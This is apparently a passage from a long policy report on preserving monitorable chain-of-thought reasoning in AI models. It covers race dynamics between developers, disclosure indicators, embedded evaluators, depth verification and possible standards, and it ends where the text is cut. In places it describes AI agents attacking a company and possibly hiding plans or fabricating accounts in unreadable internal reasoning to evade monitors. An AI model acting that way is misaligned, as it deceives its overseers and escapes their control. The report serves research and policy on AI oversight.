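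Finding faults should become more valuable as developers hand more of their own work to AI agents. If agents write a developer's code and run its experiments, any sabotage or carelessness harms that developer first. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers soon, because the same degree of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. Mowshowitz made a more commercial argument, that most people, including its developer, would not use a powerful system they could neither monitor nor rely on.

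Legible reasoning also helps a developer respond to incidents. After its agents attack a company, the developer has to find out quickly what they did, whether they might do it again, and whether it can safely keep running them. Greenblatt warned that if the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been able to reason at length in internal numbers, they could have built an elaborate false account of events without revealing the plan in their text. A developer that cannot rule this out may have to shut down useful systems for longer, and will find it harder to reassure the company its agents attacked.

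The value of customers' trust is less certain. Most customers never see a model's raw reasoning, so they can't easily reward a developer for keeping it legible. But after an accident, or when a bank or government is choosing between suppliers, a developer may have to explain why people should trust its model. A written record of the model's reasoning is easier for a non-specialist to follow than a statistical analysis of its internal numbers. This benefit depends on customers learning from a source they trust which developers have kept their models' reasoning legible.

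These private benefits give a developer a reason to keep reasoning legible even without a promise. But much of the safety benefit goes to others, so a developer that considers only the effects on itself will give up legible reasoning too early.

### Whether legibility is worth defending

The private benefits last only as long as legible reasoning remains informative, and people at OpenAI disagree about how long that will be. Joshua Achiam thought that coordinating the whole industry around such a fragile technique would be about the worst strategy imaginable, and he wanted researchers to find ways of understanding models that went far beyond the chain of thought. A colleague who posts as roon broadly agreed, and predicted that within a year, tools for reading models' internal numbers would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitors in every respect.

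Yo Shavit rejected the claim that the technique was fundamentally unsound. Researchers, many of them at OpenAI, had developed ways to measure how well it worked and how much to rely on it. A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be useful if people can tell when it is failing.

Neel Nanda called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and for understanding models, and said losing it would be a major tragedy. Although Nanda's own field is interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, Nanda objected in particular to the idea that it would make up for that loss.

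Ryan Greenblatt did not expect strong, working interpretability tools within a year. He accepted that interpretability might become more useful than chain-of-thought monitoring in that time, but only because the chain of thought might lose nearly all its value. He was also uneasy about relying on AI systems to decode the internal numbers of other AI systems.

This dispute is partly about timing. Achiam's view that legible reasoning will eventually fail is compatible with Shavit's view that developers should not hasten its end. They disagree more deeply about whether defending legible reasoning would distract the industry from finding a replacement. Events since July support both of them. Legible reasoning helped explain the attack on Hugging Face, but Astra showed how quickly it can decline.

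Shavit, Nanda and Greenblatt have the stronger case for the next year or two, because developers have no proven replacement for legible reasoning and no one has shown that protecting it slows the search for one. Achiam's argument is a better guide to how developers should use legible reasoning. A developer that treats the chain of thought as its only safeguard could keep its promise and still fail to notice a dangerous model.

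Coordination could also make the eventual loss of legibility more dangerous. If developers all avoid an efficient design for several years and their agreement then collapses, they could apply much more computing power to that design at once, and AI capabilities might jump. A promise should therefore specify how a developer will move away from legible reasoning, for example by testing a new design on small models first.

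### How beliefs about a rival can start a race

A simple model with two developers shows how these costs and benefits combine. Each developer chooses whether to keep its reasoning legible or drop it, without seeing the other's choice. The model uses three quantities:

- a is a developer's net gain from dropping legibility if its rival keeps it. It already subtracts the private benefits that the developer would lose.
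- b is the net gain from dropping legibility if the rival drops it too. It will usually be larger than a, because a developer that kept legible reasoning alone would fall behind.
- q is the chance, in the developer's opinion, that the rival will keep its reasoning legible.

The developer does best to keep its reasoning legible when its expected gain from dropping it is zero or less:

> q × a + (1 − q) × b ≤ 0

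Nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer, so the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a = −1 and b = 2, so the developer prefers to keep its reasoning legible as long as its rival does too, but would rather drop legibility than fall behind. The condition becomes −q + 2(1 − q) ≤ 0, which requires q to be at least 2/3.

If the developer is 80% confident in its rival, it expects to lose 0.4 by dropping legibility, so it keeps its promise. If a rumour reduces its confidence to 50%, it expects to gain 0.5 by dropping legibility, even though the technology hasn't changed and the rival may not have done anything wrong.

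The rumour doesn't have to be very convincing. At 80% confidence, the developer puts the odds that the rival is keeping its promise at 4 to 1. Evidence twice as likely to appear if the rival has dropped legible reasoning as if it hasn't would lower those odds to the critical 2 to 1. A leak from an anonymous employee could easily be that strong. Evidence four times as likely would lower the developer's confidence to 50%.

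If the rival sees that the developer has lost confidence, its confidence falls too, and it has a reason to move first. Economists call this an assurance game because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

The Astra rumour could have had this effect. A Mint opinion column published the week after the launch, and after Pachocki's correction, still described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as having "fired the starting gun" on a more dangerous race. OpenAI had reasons to doubt its rivals too. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relayed earlier press reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed recurrent depth. Discussing a technique doesn't mean using it, but a nervous competitor might not wait to find out whether its rivals had gone that far.

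In these conditions a promise can work without any penalty for breaking it, because its main effect is to raise q. If both developers announce the same precise limit and publish evidence of compliance, each has a selfish reason to stay within it. Lowering the monitorability tax also helps. Suppose better training reduces the gain from dropping legibility by 0.5 in both cases, so that a = −1.5 and b = 1.5. The developer then needs only 50% confidence in its rival, and the same rumour would no longer lead it to drop legibility.

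### When breaking the promise pays

Suppose unreadable reasoning becomes much more efficient, so that a = 1 and b is also positive. The developer now gains by dropping legible reasoning whatever its rival does, so reassurance about the rival won't change its decision. If the developers choose only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both will drop legible reasoning, and both may regret it, because their competitive gains largely cancel out while each loses the ability to read its own models' reasoning.

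But developers choose again with each new model, and the prospect of future cooperation can give them reason to keep the promise. Suppose each developer's payoff is L = 2 lower per round when both drop legible reasoning than when both keep it. If one detects that the other has broken its promise, it drops legible reasoning too, and cooperation ends for good. Let p be the chance of detecting a breach in any one round. Let d, between 0 and 1, be how much a developer values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now.

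A developer that breaks its promise gains a immediately. If its rival detects the breach, it loses L in every later round. The next of those losses counts for dL today, the one after it for d²L, and so on, for a total of dL/(1 − d). The breach happens to be detected only with probability p, so the expected loss is p times this total. Breaking the promise does not pay when that loss is at least as large as the immediate gain:

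> p × dL/(1 − d) ≥ a, which means p ≥ a(1 − d)/(dL)

The condition is the same for a developer that plans to go on cheating until its rival catches it, because after each undetected breach it faces the same choice again. With a = 1 and L = 2, the results are:

| Weight on the next round (d) | Detection chance needed per round (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 |
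| 1/3 | 1 |
| below 1/3 | no chance is high enough |

Patient developers need little checking to keep the promise. At d = 0.8, a one-in-eight chance of detection is enough, even though a cheat could expect to go undetected for several rounds. Outside checks, such as the disclosures about model design that Redwood Research has proposed, would therefore not have to be perfect to be useful. But the chance of detection needed rises quickly as developers become less patient.

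A developer can become less patient simply because it thinks the race is nearly over. Suppose it cares about future profits as much as present ones, but sees a 20% chance that one company will gain a decisive lead before the next round, after which cooperation would no longer matter. It would then value the next round at only 0.8 of the present one, so d is 0.8. If it thinks the chance is 50%, d falls to 0.5 and the necessary detection rate quadruples. If it thinks the chance is above two in three, even certain detection won't deter it from breaking the promise.

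A developer that believes AI will soon automate AI research could have less reason to keep the promise, since it might hope to get too far ahead for its rival to respond. It could also expect a larger immediate gain from breaking the promise. A promise that looked reliable when developers expected a decade of competition may therefore fail when they expect a year or two, even if the wording and the checks are as good as before.

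L also shrinks if both developers come to share Achiam's view that legible reasoning will soon stop working, because they then have less future cooperation to lose. A fixed end date causes the same problem. If the promise expires in December 2028, a developer has little to lose by breaking it shortly before then, and its rival knows this. It would be safer to renew the promise every year, so that it always has at least two years left.

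### Where two developers are too few

Real developers face several rivals, which makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that all its rivals will keep their promises, and considers each of them 80% reliable. With two rivals, the chance that both will is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, already too low. With five rivals, the developer would need to be about 92% sure of each.

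This calculation assumes that the rivals decide independently and that one defection does as much harm as several. A small company that dropped legible reasoning might pose so little threat that the leaders could ignore it. A developer whose promise depends on its rivals should therefore name the ones that matter. If it named every company in the industry, it would have an excuse to drop legible reasoning as soon as the least important one did.

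Developers also differ in what they stand to gain. A company that has fallen behind may see an unreadable design as its best chance to catch up, and may also have less to lose if cooperation collapses. If a = 1.5 and L = 1 for such a company, the necessary chance of detection at d = 0.8 is 0.375, three times as high as before. A leading developer that understands this will trust the company less, and may therefore drop legible reasoning even if it would have preferred to keep it.

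Research on loops gives some grounds for hope. Loops help most when a developer is short of memory, and Sukthanker and Cameron found a gain only in their smallest model. The developers with the strongest reason to use loops may therefore be those building small models for phones and laptops. A general breakthrough in latent reasoning, however, would not appeal mainly to those developers.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because the model assumes that cooperation ends permanently after one detected breach. If a test wrongly accused each of two honest developers in 5% of rounds, cooperation would have only about a 36% chance of surviving ten rounds. The detection rate needed at d = 0.8 would also rise from 0.125 to about 0.23, because developers who could lose the benefits of cooperation to a false alarm would have less reason to protect them by keeping the promise.

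A milder penalty would make mistakes less harmful. If the wronged developer dropped legible reasoning for only three rounds, cooperation could recover, but the detection rate would need to be about 0.26, assuming no false alarms. The penalty might also be hard to limit to three rounds, because returning to natural language would probably be expensive. Developers would do better to investigate a suspected breach before responding, and to start with a response they can easily undo.

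The model also treats legibility as something that a developer either keeps or drops. But a developer can reduce it gradually, by adding one loop this year and another the next, or by letting its AI models' reasoning become a little shorter each time. The rival would be reluctant to end valuable cooperation over any one of these steps, so its threat to do so is not believable. A numerical limit set in advance gives the rival a clear point at which to act.

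### What earlier research on AI races adds

Researchers had studied the general problem long before reasoning models existed. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety even if they would all prefer to invest more. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which correspond closely to the quantities in the two-developer model:

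- Each company is confident that others will cooperate (a high q).
- A company gains little by exploiting others' cooperation (a low a).
- A company that cooperates alone does not lose much by it (a low b).
- All of them gain a lot from cooperating, and all of them suffer if cooperation fails (two conditions that together make L large).

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, because companies can change the conditions by correcting mistaken beliefs about one another, collaborating on shared research problems, and opening more of their work to oversight. For legible reasoning, joint research on cheaper monitoring would be especially valuable, because it would lower both a and b and give each company less reason to worry about the others.

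Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached gloomier conclusions in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They modeled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how cautious to be, and caution slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the more cautious it has been, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They found that the danger can increase with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. The danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill.

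The teams race only once, so they have no future cooperation to protect. This is like setting d to zero in the two-developer model, and it shows what could happen if developers came to believe that the next AI model would decide everything. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, caution only slows a team down. This leaves out that legible reasoning can help a developer find faults and build a better product.

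Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about how capable the teams are can make a race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions to stay ahead. This does not necessarily conflict with the two-developer model, in which better information about a rival can prevent a race. A developer deciding whether to keep its promise needs a different kind of information, which is whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

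Developers should therefore be careful about what they publish. A depth figure given as a multiple of a public model's depth shows whether a developer has kept to a limit, but little about how good its models are. A model's no-CoT time horizon is more sensitive because it also measures capability, and a sudden rise could alarm rivals into cutting corners. A developer could give the exact figure to an outside evaluator, who would publish only whether the model is within the agreed limit.

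## How outsiders could check that the promise is being kept

Outsiders can check a promise in several ways, from reading what the developer publishes to confirming the design of its models. Stronger checks can reveal more kinds of breach, but they bring outsiders closer to the developer's trade secrets. If a developer gives its exact figures only to an outside evaluator, its rivals have to trust that the evaluator saw enough to judge those figures.

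### The developer's own report

A developer that reports on itself gives away almost no trade secrets, because it decides what to include. Its report can show a decline that it has measured and is willing to admit, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Developers sometimes admit a lot about their own failures. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders would probably not have discovered this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the report a moderately good sign, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

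Readers can't test that assumption. A self-report also misses any breach the developer hasn't noticed, such as a grader accidentally being given access to chains of thought.

Outside review helps somewhat. When the evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. Such a reviewer can catch a claim that the evidence doesn't support, but still depends on the developer for most of the evidence.

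### Published indicators

A developer has less room to be selective if it reports the same things about every model. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed five indicators for this purpose:

- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can read raw chains of thought and check relevant details of the model's design.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
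- **Faithfulness:** how well the reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer, according to several kinds of test.
- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour evades the monitor.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

The July 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treated access separately and counted only the other four as indicators. The November version added design details to account for looped models.

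Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. They gave all three full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark usually meant the developer had covered only one area or method, published the result outside its system cards, or given summaries instead of raw data.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
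|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Generally seeks to share design details with evaluators if they are highly relevant to risk | Has shared raw reasoning with METR | May share raw reasoning for a specific assurance purpose |
| Naturalness | Reports results under its own definition | Reports results under its own definition | Reports a score in line with the proposed scale |
| Faithfulness | Scores unfaithful reasoning in an automated audit | Reports some tests, with Astra doing worse in some scenarios | Has published separate research but no regular results |
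| Detection | Reports results from simulated sabotage and other adversarial tests | Reports average performance, with adversarial tests separate | Reports results from simulated sabotage and from situations meant to tempt the model |
| Uplift | Compares monitors with and without the reasoning | Was first to report this in a system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Compares actions only, reasoning only, and both |

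These disclosures can reveal a decline from one model to the next if the developer keeps its method the same. They are much less useful for comparing rivals, because the three companies use different tasks and definitions. Davies and Bearman deliberately did not prescribe particular tests, so that developers could adopt better ones and would find the indicators harder to game. But a promise with a numerical limit also needs at least one fixed test.

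Most of the indicators reveal little about trade secrets, but they show only the effects of a developer's choices. Davies and Bearman selected the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Optimisation pressure on the CoT scored 5 for how informative it would be and 1 for how well an outsider could verify it. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, but they suggest that OpenAI's firmest promise concerns one of the things outsiders are least able to check.

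Publication may not be enough to change a developer's behaviour either. Davies and Bearman pointed out that OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny for Astra's decline and still released the model.

### Testing the models from outside

Outsiders can test a developer's models themselves instead of relying on its measurements. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that, as of 22 September, the two companies were negotiating but had not concluded a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models. Each would use the other's models through an API, the interface that business customers use, and neither would keep the data.

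A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, and this arrangement would give away few secrets. But OpenAI does not show customers its raw chains of thought, so unless the agreement added that access, Anthropic could test only Astra's answers and actions, which would reveal little about legibility. The ban on keeping data could also make it harder to compare a new model with an older one.

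Outsiders with access to a released model also learn nothing from it about internal prototypes. Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which discusses a METR study of Anthropic, reports that the acceleration in AI progress appears only when the company's internal models are included. A developer could use an unreadable internal model for its own research while customers and rivals tested a legible one.

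Developers will sometimes give an outsider access to their internal models. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

An evaluator with this access can see whether the reasoning has become much shorter, drifted from ordinary language or disappeared. It can also repeat the developer's tests. It can't tell from the text whether a grader rewarded the model for writing that way, or how many loops the model ran before each word.

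The risk to secrets is greater, because rivals could train on leaked chains of thought. These sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Evaluators inside the company

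An evaluator who works inside the company could look for the causes of a decline in legibility as well as its effects. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

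Anthropic's arrangement is the more open of the two. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators will start with less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

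The METR team could check much of a promise about training, for instance by checking whether graders had seen the model's chains of thought. It could not readily check a promise about design, because Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

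OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out their terms:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to samples from the training and to monitoring records.
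- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish its results on models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's work bears most directly on legible reasoning. METR's may reveal whether the largest run damaged it, but evidence from one run can't show that OpenAI kept its promise in the others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that some assessors will also receive source code and training data, which could show whether a grader had access to chains of thought. But thezvi noted that none of the four firms has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

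The access also falls well short of an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and choose which staff Apollo interviews. METR believes evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

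An embedded evaluator may also have reasons to be lenient. The developers choose their own evaluators, and the first one Anthropic chose was Faculty, the AI business of Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

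Even a diligent evaluator may be unable to show the public its evidence. In METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. This problem is smaller for a promise with a numerical limit, because the evaluator can report whether the developer is within the limit without revealing the details.

### Redwood Research's proposal

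In September 2026, a week after Astra's launch, Redwood Research proposed a way to check a model's design. Its proposal has three parts.

First, developers would regularly publish figures for opaque serial depth, verified by a third party. The figures would cover all "near-frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Each developer would report the greatest depth among models with more than trivial use, and the depth of typical models that its staff use widely. It would also publish its method and apply it to openly available models, so that outsiders could check whether the method produced flattering results.

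Redwood Research gave two reasons for including prototypes. Public understanding of monitorability has to keep up with research on new designs, and a developer can abandon an unreadable design more easily early on. Once a company has built its products around such a design, a report that it broke its promise might come too late to change anything.

Measuring depth could miss agents sharing internal numbers with one another, because some ways of sharing add little to the measured depth. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to describe how their agents communicate, including whether the agents store shared memories in unreadable form. An evaluator could also, or instead, compare a new method's effect on no-CoT capability with its effect on overall capability. If no-CoT capability rose much more than past models would suggest, the method might be moving reasoning out of the text.

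In the second part, developers would publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with design and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check whether the developer had described them accurately, run their own experiments and report to the public. Redwood Research suggested doing this about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new method produced a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

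Third, each developer would publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the developer identifies such designs, what evidence would convince it that one of them did not reduce monitorability, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The developer would also publish any changes to the policy and give some idea of how much it invests in such designs, such as the rough share of its research computing power and the number of researchers.

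Disclosing the share of researchers who work on latent reasoning could give the earliest warning. A developer that had kept its depth low but moved a third of its researchers to latent reasoning would not yet have broken a promise about depth, but its rivals would have reason to ask what it planned. This is also one of the more sensitive disclosures, because it shows rivals where the developer expects to make progress. Redwood Research accepted that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property and thought the public interest justified it.

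The proposal would not catch every problem. A low depth doesn't make the reasoning honest, so outsiders would still need the evidence on monitorability. Six months is also a long time when a developer may release several models in a year.

### Confirming a figure without seeing the design

A developer may refuse to show its architecture to outsiders. Redwood Research argued that an evaluator could still verify the depth figure by interviewing employees, as long as staff also had a way to report a false figure to the evaluator.

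The proposal leaves the details open, but an engineer at the company could calculate each model's depth by the published method and give the evaluator the result as a multiple of an open model's depth. The evaluator would then separately interview people who designed, trained and run the models. It would ask each of them whether the figure is right, whether it includes every loop, whether anything other than written tokens carries information forward, and whether any model is missing from the list. They could answer yes or no, which would reveal little beyond the figure itself.

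Finally, the company shows all its technical staff the statement the evaluator intends to publish, and the evaluator gives them a confidential way to dispute it. An employee could say that the figure was wrong without describing the design, and the evaluator could then ask for stronger evidence or refuse to confirm the claim.

How well this check works depends on how many people know the truth and how safe they feel reporting it. Suppose 20 employees know a model's real depth, and each has a 10% chance of speaking up if the company publishes a false figure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to about 33%. If only three people know, each with a 10% chance of speaking up, the overall chance is about 27%.

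In the two-developer model described earlier, a patient developer kept its promise if it faced a 12.5% chance of detection, but one that cared half as much about the next round as about the present needed a 50% chance. A workforce afraid to report violations might therefore still deter the first developer but not the second. Real employees don't decide independently whether to report, since one dismissal can frighten all of them.

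OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make a whistleblowing channel less reliable.

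The terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI would also weaken this check. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, though OpenAI says they can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

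These rules may be reasonable protection against leaks, but they give employees no confidential way to report a false depth figure. OpenAI could fix this with a narrow exception letting any employee tell the evaluator in confidence whether a published statement about legible reasoning was true.

### Checking "within a factor of two"

Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" shows how much evidence even a short claim requires. An evaluator would need:

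1. **A counting rule.** With the earlier illustrative figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 240 for Astra, the ratio is exactly 2. But if Astra could handle texts of about a million tokens and GPT-4 only about 8,000, the formula given earlier for converting layers to steps could give each of Astra's layers about 9% more steps. The ratio would then be about 2.2, and the claim would be false.
2. **GPT-4's own depth.** The evaluator would need the unpublished figure from the original design records, and would have to know which version of GPT-4 Pachocki meant.
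3. **A complete list of models.** "Frontier models" could leave out a prototype. The evaluator could compare the list with records of the company's largest training runs.
4. **The greatest number of loops each model can use.** A model with 60 layers that ran all of them three times would have a depth of 180 layers, or 1.5 times GPT-4's assumed 120. If OpenAI later ran the same model with five loops, its depth would be 300 layers, or 2.5 times GPT-4's.
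5. **An account of what passes from one token to the next.** If the model with three loops passed its final internal numbers on to the next token, its unwritten reasoning could run to 180,000 layers' worth of processing over 1,000 tokens. That would be 1,500 times GPT-4's depth, although the figure for a single token would still be 1.5 times.
6. **Proof that the figures describe the models in use.** Someone would have to match the design files to the models that staff and customers actually run, and repeat the check after any change.
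7. **Agreement from staff.** Several people who know the design would confirm the answers in separate interviews, and others could dispute them in confidence.
8. **Test results that fit the figure.** Astra's large gain in no-CoT capability doesn't disprove Pachocki's claim, but it would tell the evaluator to look hardest at the loops and at what passes between tokens.

The counting rule can be public, and the evaluator can run the capability tests itself if it has access to the models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI could supply most of the other information through interviews, or by having one of its engineers run the published calculation while the evaluator watched. Checking that the design files match the running models is the hardest step to do without seeing the design. If OpenAI would not let even one outsider inspect those files under a confidentiality agreement, the evaluator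 should state that this part of the claim rests on the word of OpenAI's staff.

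## How law and agreements between developers could make the promise binding

A developer that breaks its promise may suffer nothing worse than a critical report from an evaluator. To hold it to a promise that has become expensive, someone has to make a breach cost more than it gains, or bring rivals under the same rule so that there is less to gain. Developers, customers and governments have five main ways to do this:

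| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What counts as a breach | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Each developer that publishes it | Rivals, by ending their own restraint | Exceeding the limit while the conditions hold | Any developer that refuses to join |
| Joint industry standard | Members of the standards body | The body, by withdrawing approval | Failing the shared test | Non-members |
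| Contract | The seller | The customer, by leaving or suing | Whatever the contract specifies | Developers that don't sell to that customer |
| Statute | Developers above a legal threshold | Regulators and courts | Violating the law, or a policy that the law makes binding | Developers below the threshold or beyond the courts' reach |
| International agreement | Governments that sign, and their developers through national law | Governments | Exceeding the agreed limit or blocking inspection | Developers in countries that don't sign |

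### The policy options and how they could backfire

Delaney, Guest and Araujo compared voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that the choice depends on how large the monitorability tax is relative to what society gains from legible reasoning. If the tax is low, companies may manage to coordinate by themselves. If it is higher, a government could require legible reasoning from every sufficiently advanced model in its jurisdiction. An international agreement might be necessary if such a rule would drive research abroad or leave the country's own industry behind.

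They also recommended three steps, however large the tax turns out to be. Developers should publish monitorability results in their system cards, governments should build the means of verification before they need them, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs in case legible reasoning is lost.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, an accompanying post by one of the report's authors, gives a less confident view. Its guess is that unreadable reasoning would probably win if it became more than about three times as efficient. The savings researchers have measured from looping so far are at most 18% of training compute, far below that threshold, so by this estimate companies should still be able to coordinate voluntarily.

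The author also worried that success could backfire. If developers avoided certain designs together and then gave up, capabilities could jump suddenly, as described earlier. The author was undecided but still leaned towards preserving legible reasoning. Small experiments with the avoided designs would show how large the jump might be, but they would also prepare a developer to break the promise.

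### Calls for a shared standard

The Astra dispute led several researchers to call for a standard covering all the leading developers. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier developer trained a "frontier-scale recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and hoped that developers would jointly commit to preventing it. AI researcher Jasmine Wang wanted several developers to adopt a commitment or standard to avoid neuralese. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to set up an industry-wide standard for monitorability, and warned that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

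Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, yet Korbak wrote that the dark day had not come. A standard would therefore need a number to separate a few loops from the design he feared. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought shared bounds were in everyone's interest, but expected that they would be hard to agree on and that there might be little time.

No such standard appears to exist as of early December 2026. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's January brief, which presents its recommendations as industry norms. It recommends that developers run standard monitorability tests once these exist and report the results "as appropriate". In November, Davies and Bearman still found that the lack of standard methods made it hard for outsiders to compare developers. Korbak cautioned in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that most policy interventions in this area involve complex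 trade-offs.

A planned standards body could eventually fill the gap. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, test the most powerful AI systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

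The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. An AI body without similar legal backing could only expel a member, which would free that member from the rules. In mid-September the three companies were still exploring the idea and had not published any rule on legible reasoning for the body to apply. The industry had not agreed on how to proceed.

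Smaller companies may also resist. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and argued that the real dispute was over who writes the rules. A limit on loops could give this complaint some merit, since loops seem to help most when a developer is short of memory. Limiting the standard to models near the frontier could address the objection.

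### A conditional commitment that developers could adopt now

The leading developers could start with something simpler than a standards body, in which each publishes the same limit and keeps to it while enough of the others do. OpenAI's version might read as follows, with the numbers and company names as placeholders:

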